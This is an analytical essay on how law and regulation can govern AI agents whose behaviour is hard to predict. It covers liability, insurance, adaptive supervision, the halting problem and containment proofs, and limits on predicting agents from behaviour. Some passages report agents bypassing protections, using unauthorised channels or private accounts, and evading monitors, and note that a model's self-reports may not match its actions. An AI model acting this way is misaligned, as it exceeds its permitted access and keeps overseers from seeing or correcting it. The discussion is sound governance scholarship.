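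American courts may consider foreseeability when they decide whether a developer owed the victim a duty of care, whether it breached that duty, and whether the breach was connected closely enough to the injury. Abungu would change the test for duty by having courts treat it as foreseeable that autonomous agents can injure people through malfunction, misuse or misalignment (pursuing aims that people did not intend). Courts would still examine breach and causation in detail, so that developers did not become liable for everything.

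Abungu argues that developers choose to trade predictability for accuracy and efficiency, so they should not be able to use the resulting unpredictability as an excuse. This is persuasive if the developer could have done the job with a more predictable design. If no such design existed, the developer's only relevant choice was whether to release the agent.

The proposal also leaves the family with a difficult case to prove. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, explains that negligence can lie anywhere in a system's design, testing, deployment or maintenance. But the family must still show what the developer should have done differently and link that failure to the death, and for a truly novel error they may find nothing. *The Foreseeability Paradox* (2026) suggests questions that a court could answer without understanding the error, such as whether unpredictable behaviour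 could do serious harm in this use and whether a person could have overridden it. *Bridging the Gap Between Tort Law and Unforeseeable AI Errors* takes nearly the opposite approach and would base liability on why the system failed, which requires developers to be able to trace how they built it.

Holding people responsible only for what they actually foresaw would reward ignorance. Reed and colleagues point out that a firm that monitors its agents closely collects evidence that it knew about their faults, while a firm that barely monitors them can say that it did not know. Courts can reduce the incentive not to monitor by asking what the firm should have known, but only if they can work out what a careful firm would have found.

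### Autonomy as an excuse

In *Using existing legal frameworks to ensure AI accountability*, Fraser looks for ways to assign fault under existing laws, including consumer, discrimination and privacy laws, and does not conclude from the need for knowledge and control that nobody is answerable. Some of these laws require an organisation to achieve a result, so a regulator need not ask whether anyone foresaw the failure.

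Data protection law largely works this way, and at least one public body has tried to use a system's autonomy as a defence. According to Reed and colleagues, the Dutch tax authority used an automated scoring system that marked thousands of benefit applicants from certain minorities as suspected fraudsters. The authority argued that no human had decided to discriminate and blamed a poorly understood model. The Dutch data protection regulator rejected this argument because an organisation is responsible for deploying such a system and using its output.

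The ICO took the same position on AI agents in October 2026. *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents* (Stan, 2026) reports that the regulator had asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute about recent tests and deployments. In some reported cases, agents had bypassed protections, used unauthorised channels or reached external systems. Richard Nevinson, the ICO's director of technology regulation, said the agents' autonomy was "not an excuse for poor compliance".

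The ICO accepts in *Data protection and privacy risks* that developers and deployers lack full control over what an agent does, but argues that they still control whether to deploy it and how much risk to tolerate. This ties responsibility to control over those earlier decisions. An organisation does not have to foresee exactly what its agent will do, only that an agent of this kind might do something it shouldn't.

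The ICO also states in *Innovation opportunities* that agentic systems must never take actions that break the law. Nobody can guarantee this for an agent that works out its own methods, so an organisation that took the requirement literally could deploy very few agentic systems. The requirement makes more sense as a statement about who will be held responsible for a breach.

Duties to achieve a result are less strict in practice than they sound. Reed and colleagues find that regulators often go easier on firms that followed official guidance, and have trouble justifying heavy penalties for isolated failures when the firm had good internal controls. This lowers the duty to something like due diligence, which is stricter than reasonable care but less than a guarantee. The ICO's October statement imposed no penalties, and Neely (2026) notes in *AI agents* that it reported only enquiries and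 commitments and found nobody in breach.

The ICO is still forming its position. It acknowledged in October that current ways of training AI models make it hard for developers to comply with data protection law, and it is raising the problem with the government. It also asked for evidence on agents by 20 November, including on their security, the logs they keep and which organisation counts as the data controller. *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the answers will feed into a statutory code. The UK's financial regulator is further behind. Its Mills Review (2026) recognises that it may be hard to identify a responsible person when an agent acts, and according to Reed and colleagues it leaves the question of an autonomy defence to later reform.

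### Paying for harm that nobody foresaw

Under strict liability, a company pays for certain harms even if it took every possible care. Selbst gives the standard example of a soda bottle that explodes because of a production error. The bottler cannot know which bottle will explode, but if it knows roughly how many will, it can add the cost to the price of the soda or buy insurance. Selbst also mentions a proposal to treat a driverless car as free of defects if the data show that it is at least twice as safe as human drivers. A court would then judge an accident rate and would not have to decide whether engineers should have anticipated one strange crash.

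Lior (2024) argues in *Holding AI Accountable* that victims must prove foreseeability and predictability even in strict liability cases. This is true in a limited sense. Courts usually confine strict liability to the kind of harm that makes the thing dangerous, so a tiger's keeper may not be liable if a visitor trips over it while it sleeps. But that kind of harm, in this case mauling, is much easier to foresee than the timing of a particular attack.

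Strict liability and insurance are therefore good evidence that responsibility does not require foresight of the particular harm. They work well for frequent, independent accidents of moderate size, but badly for some of the AI accidents that people fear most.

One problem is that many copies of a system can fail together. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 delivery robots, each with a 1% chance of an accident in a given year. If the accidents are independent, the insurer can expect about 100 a year, and between 80 and 120 in roughly 95% of years. Now suppose the robots never crash separately, but each year there is a 1% chance of a software fault that makes all of them crash. The average is still 100 accidents a year, but 99 years out of 100 have none and the other has 10,000. An insurer that had set aside enough for 120 claims would go bankrupt in that year, and most of the victims would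 get nothing.

Reed and colleagues expect similar trouble in finance. If firms use agents with overlapping training data and similar underlying models, the agents may all adopt the same strategy without any agreement and move the market very fast. Many of these firms also depend on the same few suppliers of cloud computing and models. Reed and colleagues go too far when they say that correlated behaviour by humans is always intentional, since people in a bank run don't coordinate either. But their worry does not depend on that claim, because agents can act faster than depositors and may resemble one another more.

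Insurers also need a record of losses. A disaster with a 1% chance of happening each year has a 74% chance of not happening in 30 years (0.99³⁰ ≈ 0.74), so 30 years without one is weak evidence that it is impossible. New technologies have no such record, and an adaptive system may change so much that its early record no longer applies.

Some losses are also too large or too final for payment to put right. Compensation can replace a wrecked car but not a dead patient. A company cannot pay more than it and its insurers have, so liability gives it little extra reason to prevent a disaster ten times that size. Protection from such disasters requires conditions set in advance, and setting them again requires forecasts. The most important forecast is how bad the worst outcome could be, because its likelihood may be impossible to estimate.

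### Does adaptation make results less predictable?

Reed and colleagues describe agents that decide how to reach a goal set by the user. An agent can change its methods as it gets new information, and can recruit other AI systems to help. Its typical behaviour may also shift as its interactions accumulate, which some researchers call "runtime behavioural drift". A supervisor who discovers that an agent broke a rule in March therefore learns little about whether that agent, or another firm's, will break it in June.

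Selbst gives another reason to expect courts to have trouble keeping up. Judges normally learn from experience what counts as reasonable care with a new technology. Corporate secrecy, differences between uses and the speed of development may all prevent them from learning this about AI. A court may rule on one version of a system after its developer has replaced it several times.

Varied actions can make results less varied, as an autopilot shows. It holds an aircraft at a fixed height by constantly moving the control surfaces in response to gusts that nobody can forecast. In a simple model, each gust pushes the aircraft up or down by about 10 feet at random. Without correction, the errors accumulate, and after 100 gusts the aircraft will typically be about 10 × √100 = 100 feet from its intended height. If the autopilot removes half of the remaining error before each new gust, the typical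 distance settles at 10 / √(1 − 0.5²), or about 11.5 feet, however long the flight lasts. The control movements are as unpredictable as the wind, but the height, which is what matters to passengers, stays close to the intended one.

Adaptation can make a result more predictable while making the actions that produce it less predictable. The iLet insulin pump, which is adaptive in the strict sense that a simple autopilot is not, changes its doses to keep the user's blood sugar in range. Keeping the doses constant would make the pump's actions easier to predict, but the user's blood sugar might become harder to predict as their body changed.

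This defence of adaptation holds only if the system has a correct goal and accurate measurements of how close it is to that goal. In 2018 and 2019, false sensor readings caused flight-control software on two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft to push the nose down repeatedly to correct an error that did not exist. Both aircraft crashed, and 346 people died.

The methods also have to be harmless, and a forecast that an agent will succeed does not cover the harm it may do along the way. People care how a software agent gets its results, even though they don't care where an aircraft's control surfaces are at a given moment. An agent that reliably books the cheapest flight may do so by reading private email or using somebody else's account. The ICO's enquiries concerned this kind of problem, in which an agent pursued its goal through systems it had no permission to use.

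Sometimes people want unpredictable behaviour, as with the marketing speech whose wording was meant to surprise. Similarly, a program that proposes molecules is useful to a chemist only if it proposes some the chemist couldn't have predicted. But the chemist does need to know that nobody will make a dangerous molecule without checking it first.

Unpredictability also helps against opponents. Imagine a guard who can watch only one of two doors each night. If the guard follows a pattern, a burglar who learns it can break in every time. If the guard tosses a coin to choose a door, the burglar will meet the guard on half the attempts and cannot improve on that by watching. The building's owner can forecast this rate without knowing where the guard will be. If the guard tosses the coins in advance and gives the owner a list of the results, the owner can also predict which door will be guarded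 each night. Regulators could ask for the same arrangement with a security system, so that they can predict its behaviour but attackers can't, though it would be difficult to keep the list from leaking.

### Adaptive governance

In this argument, governance happens once, before a system is used, and relies on a long-term forecast. Under adaptive governance, regulators set provisional conditions, watch the results and revise the conditions as they learn, so a forecast has to hold only until the next revision.

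Suppose version three of the pump learns a bad limit that makes 1 dose in 500 dangerous, and staff take a week to notice and switch the pumps off. If a regulator has allowed 50 pumps, each giving 20 doses a day, patients will receive 2 dangerous doses a day, or 14 in the week. With 5,000 pumps, they would receive 1,400. The regulator could prevent most of these without foreseeing the fault, as long as it started with few pumps and knew how quickly staff would notice.

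At present, regulators mostly review what firms tell them after the event. Reed and colleagues recommend giving human reviewers access to an agent's logs while it is running, a clear way to report problems upwards, and possibly the authority to suspend the system. They also doubt that regulators can learn enough about every use of AI to write detailed rules for it. Firms may have to design their own safeguards and share much more information with regulators, who would rely less on their own foresight and more on the firms' honesty.

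Monitoring on this scale would itself need automation. The Mills Review recommends that the UK's financial regulator build supervisory agents, and the ICO suspects that organisations may need them to keep track of the agents they already have. The supervisory agents' own predictability would then need checking. Reed and colleagues also warn that training may encourage agents to find ways around monitoring. If an agent does this, a monitor that reports no problems may have missed them.

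Adaptive governance therefore reduces the need for prediction without removing it. Someone still has to predict that faults will show up quickly, that people can then stop the system, and that the damage in the meantime will be tolerable. These predictions are reasonable for fifty closely watched pumps, but much less so for software that can copy itself or act across the world in seconds, or for a harm that takes years to appear.

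### What each instrument needs

The instruments of governance need different forecasts, so the same system can be predictable enough for one and not for another.

| Instrument | What somebody must be able to predict | What can stay unpredictable | What makes it fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban | That the harm from use could be bad enough to justify losing the benefits, and that people will mostly obey | How often, when and by what route the harm would occur | The benefits are too large to give up, or the ban is too hard to enforce |
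| Licence | The rate and severity of harm under the licensed conditions, for as long as the licence lasts | Single actions | The system or its surroundings change before the licence expires |
| Supervision | That faults will show up, and that someone can act on them before the damage is too great | Which fault will appear | Harm is hidden, very fast or irreversible |
| Liability based on fault | The kind of harm, and a precaution that would have reduced it | The exact chain of events | Nobody can say what a careful person would have done differently |
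| Strict liability | The kind of harm, and roughly what it will cost | Which accidents will happen, and why | The damage exceeds what the company can pay, or nobody can trace its source |
| Insurance | Total claims in a year, including how many could arrive together | Which customers will claim | There is no record of losses, or many copies fail at once |

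## Theoretical limits on predicting behaviour

Every instrument of governance relies on somebody's forecast, so it matters whether some forecasts are impossible. Theorists have proved limits on two kinds of forecaster. The first has the system's complete program but cannot always work out what the program will do. The second can calculate anything but has only observed the system from outside, as a hospital does with a pump whose maker keeps the software secret.

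### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

The halting problem is to find one method that can tell, for any program and any input, whether the program will finish or run forever. Running the program settles the question only if it stops, because a program that is still running after a year might stop the next day.

Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no such method exists. Suppose somebody had written a program H that always gave the right answer, "stops" or "runs forever". A programmer could then use H to build a contrary program, D:

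1. D receives the text of some program as its input.
2. D uses H to find out whether that program would stop if it received its own text as input.
3. If H's answer is "stops", D loops forever. If H's answer is "runs forever", D stops.

When D is run on its own text, it runs forever if H's answer is "stops", and stops if H's answer is "runs forever". H is wrong about D either way, so no program can do what H was supposed to do. *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) compares D to an author who looks up in a library catalogue whether their book will have a sequel, and then does the opposite.

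In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended this result to any property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack. He proved that no method can decide, for every program, whether it has such a property. Rice's theorem does not cover properties of the program's text, such as its length, which anyone can check by counting the lines. *Intent-Driven Computing* (2026) gives two everyday examples that the theorem does cover: whether an agent stays within its refund limit, and whether it connects only to approved software.

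The proof turns a question about behaviour into a question about whether a program halts. A programmer can write software for a pump that first runs any chosen program internally, delivering nothing, and delivers a fatal dose only if that program halts. The pump is dangerous exactly when the program halts, so a checker that could always tell dangerous pumps from safe ones would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. The same argument works for other properties if the programmer replaces the fatal dose with behaviour that changes whether the software has the property.

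The theorem also covers agents that interact with their surroundings. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) treats an agent and its environment as one joint computation and any randomness as an extra input. This works as long as a computer could in principle simulate the environment.

An inspector can confirm that a program is dangerous by running it until it does something dangerous, but cannot confirm that it is safe this way, because a program that has behaved well for a thousand steps may misbehave on the next. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, proves that no set of rules, however long, can identify every safe program and no unsafe ones if each verdict needs evidence that a machine can check in finite time. For example, suppose a program searches for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and does something forbidden if it finds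 one. The program is safe only if Goldbach's conjecture, which has been unproven since 1742, is true.

Some rules, such as one that a program must eventually answer every request, are even harder to check. Pérez-Acle shows that inspectors can't always confirm violations of this rule either, because a customer who has waited a week may still get an answer.

### What Alfonseca and Yampolskiy conclude

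In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) apply this reasoning to superintelligence, a hypothetical AI far more capable than any person. They argue that containing one would require a program that determines whether a plan will harm humans, and a second program that blocks harmful plans. To show that the first program cannot exist, they use the same construction as in the fatal pump example, this time with a program that runs a puzzle and then harms humans.

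This proves only that no checker works for all programs. To apply the result to a superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that such a machine could run any program, with input as complex as the state of the world. They conclude that total containment is impossible and that the best possible outcome is a small but positive error rate.

*Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) mentions Rice's theorem but gives a separate proof that nobody can accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions. If a person could predict them, that person could make the same decisions and so would be as intelligent as the superintelligence. This contradicts the definition of a superintelligence as smarter than any person.

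The proof shows at most that nobody can predict all the decisions unaided. A person might still predict many of them, or predict them with a computer's help. For example, a poor chess player can predict a chess program's next move in every position by running a copy of the program.

Yampolskiy's paper allows for more prediction than its title suggests. Statistical forecasts can beat chance, and people can often predict an outcome without predicting the steps, as in chess. Yampolskiy also cites physicists who found that some processes are predictable in outline, although predicting their details requires simulating every step. According to Vinge's Principle, whoever designs an agent smarter than themselves has to approve the design without knowing exactly what the agent will do. Regulators who approve an autonomous system are in much the same position.

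Yampolskiy concludes that completely safe AI will always be impossible, but that AI can be made safer. This matters less for governance than it seems to, because regulators stopped expecting certainty about infusion pumps and nuclear plants long ago.

*Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* (Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues, 2026) applies this argument to software agents and argues that perfect alignment (agents acting consistently with human values) is mathematically unattainable. It suggests letting agents with different aims keep one another in check. In the experiments, language models debated ten ethical topics, and the researchers measured how far the models' stated opinions shifted. These shifts are weak evidence that a mixture of agents would prevent harm.

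### Arbitrary programs and particular ones

The main reply to the Alfonseca paper came within weeks from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge. CSER's *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) points out that Rice's theorem rules out a method that works for every program, while engineers want to know about particular ones. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is predictable. Similarly, mathematicians can prove Pythagoras' theorem even though no method can prove or disprove every mathematical statement.

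An example that Alfonseca and colleagues use to support their argument also shows that particular machines can be predicted even when no general method exists. A busy beaver is the very simple machine that writes the most symbols before stopping, among all machines of its size that eventually stop. No general method can identify busy beavers. When Alfonseca and colleagues wrote, mathematicians had not settled the case of machines with five internal states, because they could not prove that about 40 of these machines would run forever. Alfonseca and colleagues argued that if machines this small are so hard to predict, a superintelligence must be harder. But in 2024 an online collaboration settled the five-state case with a computer-checked proof. The proof used arguments fitted to particular machines, which the impossibility of a general method does not rule out.

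The theorem also applies to every phone app, as Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge. Nobody can check arbitrary apps for safety, yet people use them daily with few disasters. Treating AI more strictly than other software therefore requires a reason other than the theorem, such as how much the system can do or how quickly it changes.

Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated the objection that engineers can verify restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains. They accept this, but argue that a machine built to help with epidemics or climate change could not be restricted in this way. CSER argues that even a very capable AI need not run arbitrary programs, since the problems people want solved are not arbitrary. This answer was stronger in 2021 than it is now, because many agents now routinely write and run new programs.

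A gatekeeper can still refuse any program whose safety it cannot establish. Pérez-Acle shows that this is compatible with the theorem, as long as the gatekeeper doesn't have to admit every safe program. It needs only a checkable list that includes everything it must allow and nothing it must refuse. However, it will turn away some harmless programs, including some not much longer than its own rules.

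A programmer can supply a proof of safety with a program. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that AI will make such proofs far cheaper. Language models can write them even though they make mistakes, because a separate program checks each proof and rejects the bad ones.

A proof needs an exact definition of what the program must not do, and the theorems assume that one exists. Alfonseca and colleagues, for example, assume an explicit operation that harms humans. A drug pump has no such operation, because the same dose can help one patient and kill another. Engineers can prove that a pump never delivers more than 10 milligrams an hour, but not that it never harms anyone. The lack of an exact definition of harm would remain an obstacle even if the halting problem had a solution.

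The theorems also do not limit how accurate a forecast can be on average. They rule out a checker that is right about every program, but allow one that is right 99.99% of the time about the programs a hospital actually runs, which would have an excellent Brier score. Pérez-Acle tested 2.2 million random programs and found that the problem comes from programs built to defeat the checker, not from typical ones. The theorems therefore matter most for a system that can examine the method used to predict it and has been trained, deliberately or not, to evade that method.

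### Limits on time and memory

The halting problem depends on programs that could run forever with unlimited memory, which no real machine can do. Melo and colleagues note that an ordinary neural network does a fixed amount of arithmetic for each input and then stops. If its input has a fixed length, an inspector could in principle try every possible input and answer any question about its outputs.

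In practice, testing every possible input works only when the inputs are small. Suppose version two of the pump, whose learned limits are frozen, describes each patient and dose in 40 bits (40 yes-or-no facts). It then has 2⁴⁰ possible inputs, or about a trillion, and a computer that tests a million a second would finish in about 13 days. With 100 bits, the same computer would need about 40 quadrillion years. Even a small medical image contains far more than 100 bits.

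*Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (2024) finds a similar pattern for transformers, the kind of neural network behind most language models. It examines whether any input exists that would make a given network produce a given result. For some idealised transformers, no method can answer this in every case. A method exists if the input has a maximum length, or if certain transformers calculate with a fixed number of digits, as real hardware does, but that method may take too long to be practical.

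Pérez-Acle proves that a checker that always predicts programs' behaviour correctly must, for some programs, take essentially as long as running them. If a checker could correctly determine in one minute what any program would do in its first hour, a programmer could write a program that spends its first minute running the checker on itself and then does the opposite of what the checker predicted. The checker would be wrong about that program, so no such checker can exist.

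A language model that can write at most 1,000 words always stops, but an agent that calls the model repeatedly until a task is finished may not. Melo and colleagues propose a counter on the whole agent that forces it to stop after a set number of steps. This makes it possible in principle to check whether the agent is safe, but it does not make the agent safe, because an agent can send a disastrous email in its first ten steps.

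Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, replies to Melo and colleagues that a check on one finite system covers only that system. If the system rewrites itself, it has to be checked again, and no method can tell for every self-modifying system whether it will stay safe after its next change. The proof again uses Rice's theorem, which applies because some programs stay safe after changing themselves and others do not. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that people can certify lasting safety only for systems that have stopped changing their behaviour.

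Even if no general method can predict the behaviour of every self-modifying system, engineers can design a particular system so that some of its properties are easy to prove. Suppose a drug pump relearns its dose limit every night by a method nobody understands, but a final line of code, which the learning cannot alter, replaces any limit above 14 milligrams with 14. An engineer can then prove in one step that the limit will never exceed 14 milligrams, although the pump keeps changing.

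Gumbau Mezquita also argues that one AI cannot solve the problem by supervising another, because a supervisor able to audit a general AI would itself be a general AI and need its own supervisor. But a proof checker can be far simpler than the system that writes the proofs, so this regress is a serious problem only where nobody can produce a proof. That is currently the case for most of what people want from a language model.

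### Predicting an agent from its past behaviour

Buyers and regulators often can't see a system's program. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) ask how far an agent's behaviour in one environment determines its choices in another. They assume a forecaster who sees only behaviour but has unlimited observations and computing power.

Bellot and colleagues assume that the agent acts as if guided by a world model, a representation of what causes what. The model consists of functions that calculate each variable from other variables and hidden factors, plus a probability for each combination of values the hidden factors can take. To calculate the effect of fixing a variable by hand, which they call an intervention, one replaces that variable's function with a constant and recalculates the rest. They claim only that such a model would describe the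 agent's behaviour, not that the agent contains one.

The agent chooses the decision with the highest expected utility according to its world model. Utility is a score between 0 and 1, such as the reward used in training. The agent is "grounded" if, for every decision it could take, its world model gives each result the same probability as it has in the training environment. A grounded agent may still have wrong expectations about other environments.

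An agent is "weakly predictable" in a new situation if a forecaster can rule out at least one decision because the agent would not take it under any world model that fits the observations. It is "strongly predictable" if the forecaster can rule out every decision but one. Weak predictability can be enough for a regulator if the decision ruled out is the dangerous one.

### Two models of the same patients

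Bellot and colleagues illustrate this with an AI agent that chooses between two treatments, 0 and 1. A patient's blood pressure has two levels, also 0 and 1. Hidden factors divide patients into five equally common types, which the forecaster cannot see. The agent is grounded, and its utility is 1 if the patient recovers and 0 otherwise.

Now some patients start taking a second drug that fixes blood pressure at level 1. The forecaster wants to know which treatment the agent will choose for them. Two world models, called A and B here, fit all past observations:

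| Patient type | Usual blood pressure | What works at usual pressure (both models) | What works with pressure fixed at 1 (model A) | What works with pressure fixed at 1 (model B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Treatment 1 | Treatment 1 | Treatment 1 |
| 2 | 0 | Treatment 1 | Neither | Treatment 0 |
| 3 | 0 | Treatment 0 | Treatment 1 | Treatment 0 |
| 4 | 1 | Both | Both | Both |
| 5 | 0 | Neither | Treatment 1 | Treatment 0 |

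At their usual blood pressure, 60% of patients recover on treatment 1 (types 1, 2 and 4) and 40% on treatment 0 (types 3 and 4). Both models give these figures and the same frequency for each result at each blood pressure, so no amount of further observation in the old environment could distinguish them.

Once the second drug fixes blood pressure at level 1, the models predict different choices. Under model A, 80% of patients would recover on treatment 1 and 20% on treatment 0, so the agent would choose treatment 1. Under model B, 40% would recover on treatment 1 and 80% on treatment 0, so the agent would choose treatment 0. The models make the same predictions for types 1 and 4, whose blood pressure was already at level 1. They differ on types 2, 3 and 5 because nobody has observed these patients at that blood pressure.

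The forecaster can calculate how far the possible models differ. Types 1 and 4 make up 40% of patients, and all of them recover on treatment 1. In the worst case for treatment 1, no other patients recover on it, so its recovery rate is 0.4. Among the patients already at level 1, treatment 0 cures only type 4, who are 20% of all patients. In the best case for treatment 0, it also cures the other 60%, so its recovery rate is 0.8. Treatment 1's advantage over treatment 0 could therefore be as low as 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4.

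In the reverse comparison, treatment 0 has a worst case of 0.2 and treatment 1 has a best case of 1.0, so treatment 0's advantage could be as low as −0.8. The forecaster can rule out a treatment only if the lower bound on the other treatment's advantage is above zero. Both lower bounds are negative, so the forecaster can rule out neither treatment, and the agent is not even weakly predictable.

The first theorem of Bellot and colleagues generalises this calculation. After an intervention, a grounded agent is weakly predictable if and only if the worst case for one decision is better than the best case for another. To calculate these cases, the forecaster takes the results already observed under the new conditions and assumes the worst or the best about everyone else. The "only if" part sets a limit on prediction because, when this condition fails, some pair of world models fits all the observations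 but leads to opposite choices.

The test is easier to pass if the new conditions were already common in the old environment. In the medical example, everyone at level 1 recovered on treatment 1 and half recovered on treatment 0. With the same rates but a share *p* of patients at level 1, treatment 1's smallest possible advantage would be *p* + 0.5*p* − 1. This is −0.4 when *p* is 0.4, and rises above zero when *p* exceeds two-thirds. Above that threshold, a regulator could rule out treatment 0 without knowing anything about how the agent works.

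### How the bounds change under weaker assumptions

Real agents rarely meet the theorem's conditions exactly, so Bellot and colleagues relax them in turn. The table gives the smallest possible advantage of each treatment over the other in the medical example, where −1 means that the observations provide no information.

| Situation | Treatment 1 over treatment 0 | Treatment 0 over treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|
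| Grounded agent, blood pressure fixed at 1 | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| The agent's probabilities may be off by up to 0.1 | −0.55 | −0.88 |
| The agent pursues a proxy that agrees with recovery at least 90% of the time | −0.64 | −0.82 |
| New population in which 90% of patients have blood pressure 1, for unknown reasons | −0.55 | −1 |
| Blood pressure will change in some unknown way | −1 | −1 |

The bounds in the second row come from random sampling, so they can miss the worst case. Calculating the worst case directly gives slightly lower values of −0.6 and −0.9.

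In the third row, the agent has learned to pursue its own measure of health instead of actual recovery. When a patient recovers, this measure counts the patient as healthy with probability at least 0.9. The forecaster does not know how it classifies patients who stay ill. If the forecaster knew nothing about how the measure relates to recovery, both bounds would be −1.

The last row may matter most for governance. If people know only that something about blood pressure will change, they cannot use past behaviour to rule out any decision. Bellot and colleagues prove this for every grounded agent, not just the medical one. A record of past behaviour therefore cannot by itself support a manufacturer's promise that a pump will cope with "changing conditions".

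Observing the agent in several environments can also tighten the bounds, especially if experimenters have already fixed some of the relevant variables there. Knowing something about the causes can help too, for example that no hidden factor affects both blood pressure and recovery once age is taken into account.

### Is the agent competent and optimising?

All these results assume an agent that understands its training environment and chooses the best option it can find. Bellot and colleagues accept that some systems may not be this rational or consistent, and they allow for agents that reliably reject an option only if it is worse than another by some margin. The forecaster can then rule out an option only by showing that another is better by more than that margin, so fewer options can be ruled out.

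Without any such assumption, it would be logically possible for the agent to do anything in a new environment. An agent that had always chosen treatment 1 might switch to treatment 0 for no reason. The assumption lets the forecaster use what the agent wants to predict what it will do.

A forecaster who knows the agent's rule doesn't need the assumption. Version one of the pump optimises nothing, but anyone who has read its limit knows it will block 12 milligrams whatever the patient's blood pressure. Bellot and colleagues note that developers might train an agent never to take certain harmful actions, whatever their expected utility. If the training worked, people could rule out those actions even where they couldn't do so using the theorem.

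The bounds also treat all models that fit the observations the same way, however contrived the models are. Someone who thought model A ten times as likely as model B, and no other model plausible, would forecast treatment 1 with a probability of 10/11, or about 91%. Such a forecast could be very useful to an insurer. But the ten-to-one odds need a basis, such as experience with similar agents, and people have little such experience when an agent is of a new kind.

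The bounds are too optimistic in other respects. They assume unlimited data and require records of every decision tried in every circumstance. A competent agent that always prescribes treatment 1 will produce no evidence about treatment 0. The bounds may also be unreliable where an agent's actions affect the situations it later faces, as happens whenever a pump learns from nurses who have adjusted to it.

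### What access to a system's internals could add

In the medical example, the missing information is in the agent's world model. An engineer who could read it would see whether it was model A or model B. Even one number from it might be enough. Suppose the engineer found that the agent expected fewer than a third of the patients at level 0 to recover on treatment 0 after taking the second drug. Treatment 0's expected recovery rate would then be below 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4. Treatment 1's is at least 0.4, so the engineer could rule out treatment 0.

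Some of an agent's beliefs may be impossible to infer from its behaviour. Bellot and colleagues prove this for one definition of fairness, under which a person should get the same result as they would have if they had belonged to a different group. An agent that expects its decisions to meet this definition can behave identically to one that doesn't. A regulator who wants to know whether a lending agent "intends" to be fair in this sense would have to examine its internal workings.

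In *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, Nguyen (2026) observes that mathematics and code specify neural networks completely, so researchers, unlike physicists, do not have to wonder whether their equations match the real thing. Prediction is limited because people cannot make sense of these equations, which may involve trillions of adjustable numbers. According to Nguyen, researchers can predict some broad regularities, such as that more computing power tends to improve performance, but these predictions rarely hold outside closely related settings.

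Researchers have had some success identifying what small systems represent internally. Bellot and colleagues cite a 2022 study of a network trained on written moves from the board game Othello. The network had developed an internal representation of the board, which it used to predict legal moves even in positions it had not seen. The medical forecaster lacks this kind of information. The Othello researchers knew what to look for because the board has 64 squares and the rules are fixed, but nobody has a list of everything a hospital agent might represent.

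An engineer with a copy of the agent could run it on simulated patients who take the second drug and observe what it does. This works only if somebody thinks of the second drug beforehand and the agent behaves the same way in the simulation as on the ward. Asking a language model what it would do takes even less work, but Bellot and colleagues warn that its answer may not match its behaviour.

Complete access to the program would give an engineer the missing information. The engineer could then run the program on any one patient, but might still be unable to check it on all possible patients in a reasonable time. Melo and colleagues therefore want developers to build networks with provable properties from the start, instead of training them and trying to interpret them afterwards.

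If the system is adaptive, like version three of the pump, what the engineer reads can also go out of date.

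## When the system and its environment change each other

A forecast can change what it describes if people act on it. Suppose a hospital announces that its pumps will block 5% of doses next month. Nurses who think that is too many may start entering smaller doses, which would make the forecast wrong. Version three of the pump would then learn new limits from the smaller doses, and the nurses would react to those limits.

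In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern concluded that economic forecasting was impossible. According to *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), a survey of forecasts that affect their own outcomes, he argued that any forecast with enough authority and reach would cause economic activity that changed the result.

### Can a published forecast still come true?

Two papers from 1954 showed that Morgenstern had overstated his case. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani wrote about prices, and Herbert Simon wrote about elections, where a published poll may draw voters towards the leader or the underdog.

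Let *f* be the share of the vote that a pollster publishes for a candidate, and *R(f)* the share the candidate then gets. The result cannot be lower than a forecast of 0% or higher than a forecast of 100%, so as *f* rises from 0 to 100%, *R(f)* starts at or above *f* and ends at or below it. If *R* has no sudden jumps, *R(f)* must equal *f* for some *f*, and a pollster who publishes that number will be right even though voters react to it.

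The proof shows that such a number exists but not that anyone can find it. In *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, Palacio-Vera (2023) points out that to find it, the forecaster would have to know *R*, including how much the public believes the forecaster. In *On the predictability of economic events*, Jordan (1980) studied a model of a whole economy under uncertainty and found that a statistically correct public forecast may not exist unless it uses a very narrow class of data.

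The proof also assumes that people's reactions change smoothly with the prediction, which is not always true. A school may give extra help to every student whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cutoff, so a tiny change in the prediction can make a large difference to the student. *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023) reports that some critics think smooth reactions are so unrealistic that the 1954 result rarely applies.

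A forecaster can get around the jumps by choosing between forecasts at random. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) describes an event whose probability is one percentage point higher than the forecast if the forecast is 50% or less, and one point lower otherwise, so no single forecast can be right. But a forecaster who tosses a coin each day to choose between 50% and slightly above 50% will be right on average, because the two errors cancel. Perdomo proves that forecasters can always find randomised forecasts that are right on average, and can find them efficiently from data, without knowing how people will react.

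However, being right on average may be of very little use. The coin-tossing forecaster gets a Brier score of about 0.25, no better than somebody who says 50% every time. A forecaster who announced 0% would make the event happen only 1% of the time and score 0.01.

### Corrections that settle and corrections that don't

Most forecasters do not know *R*, so they correct their last forecast. Whether this works depends on how strongly people react to the forecast, as two invented examples show.

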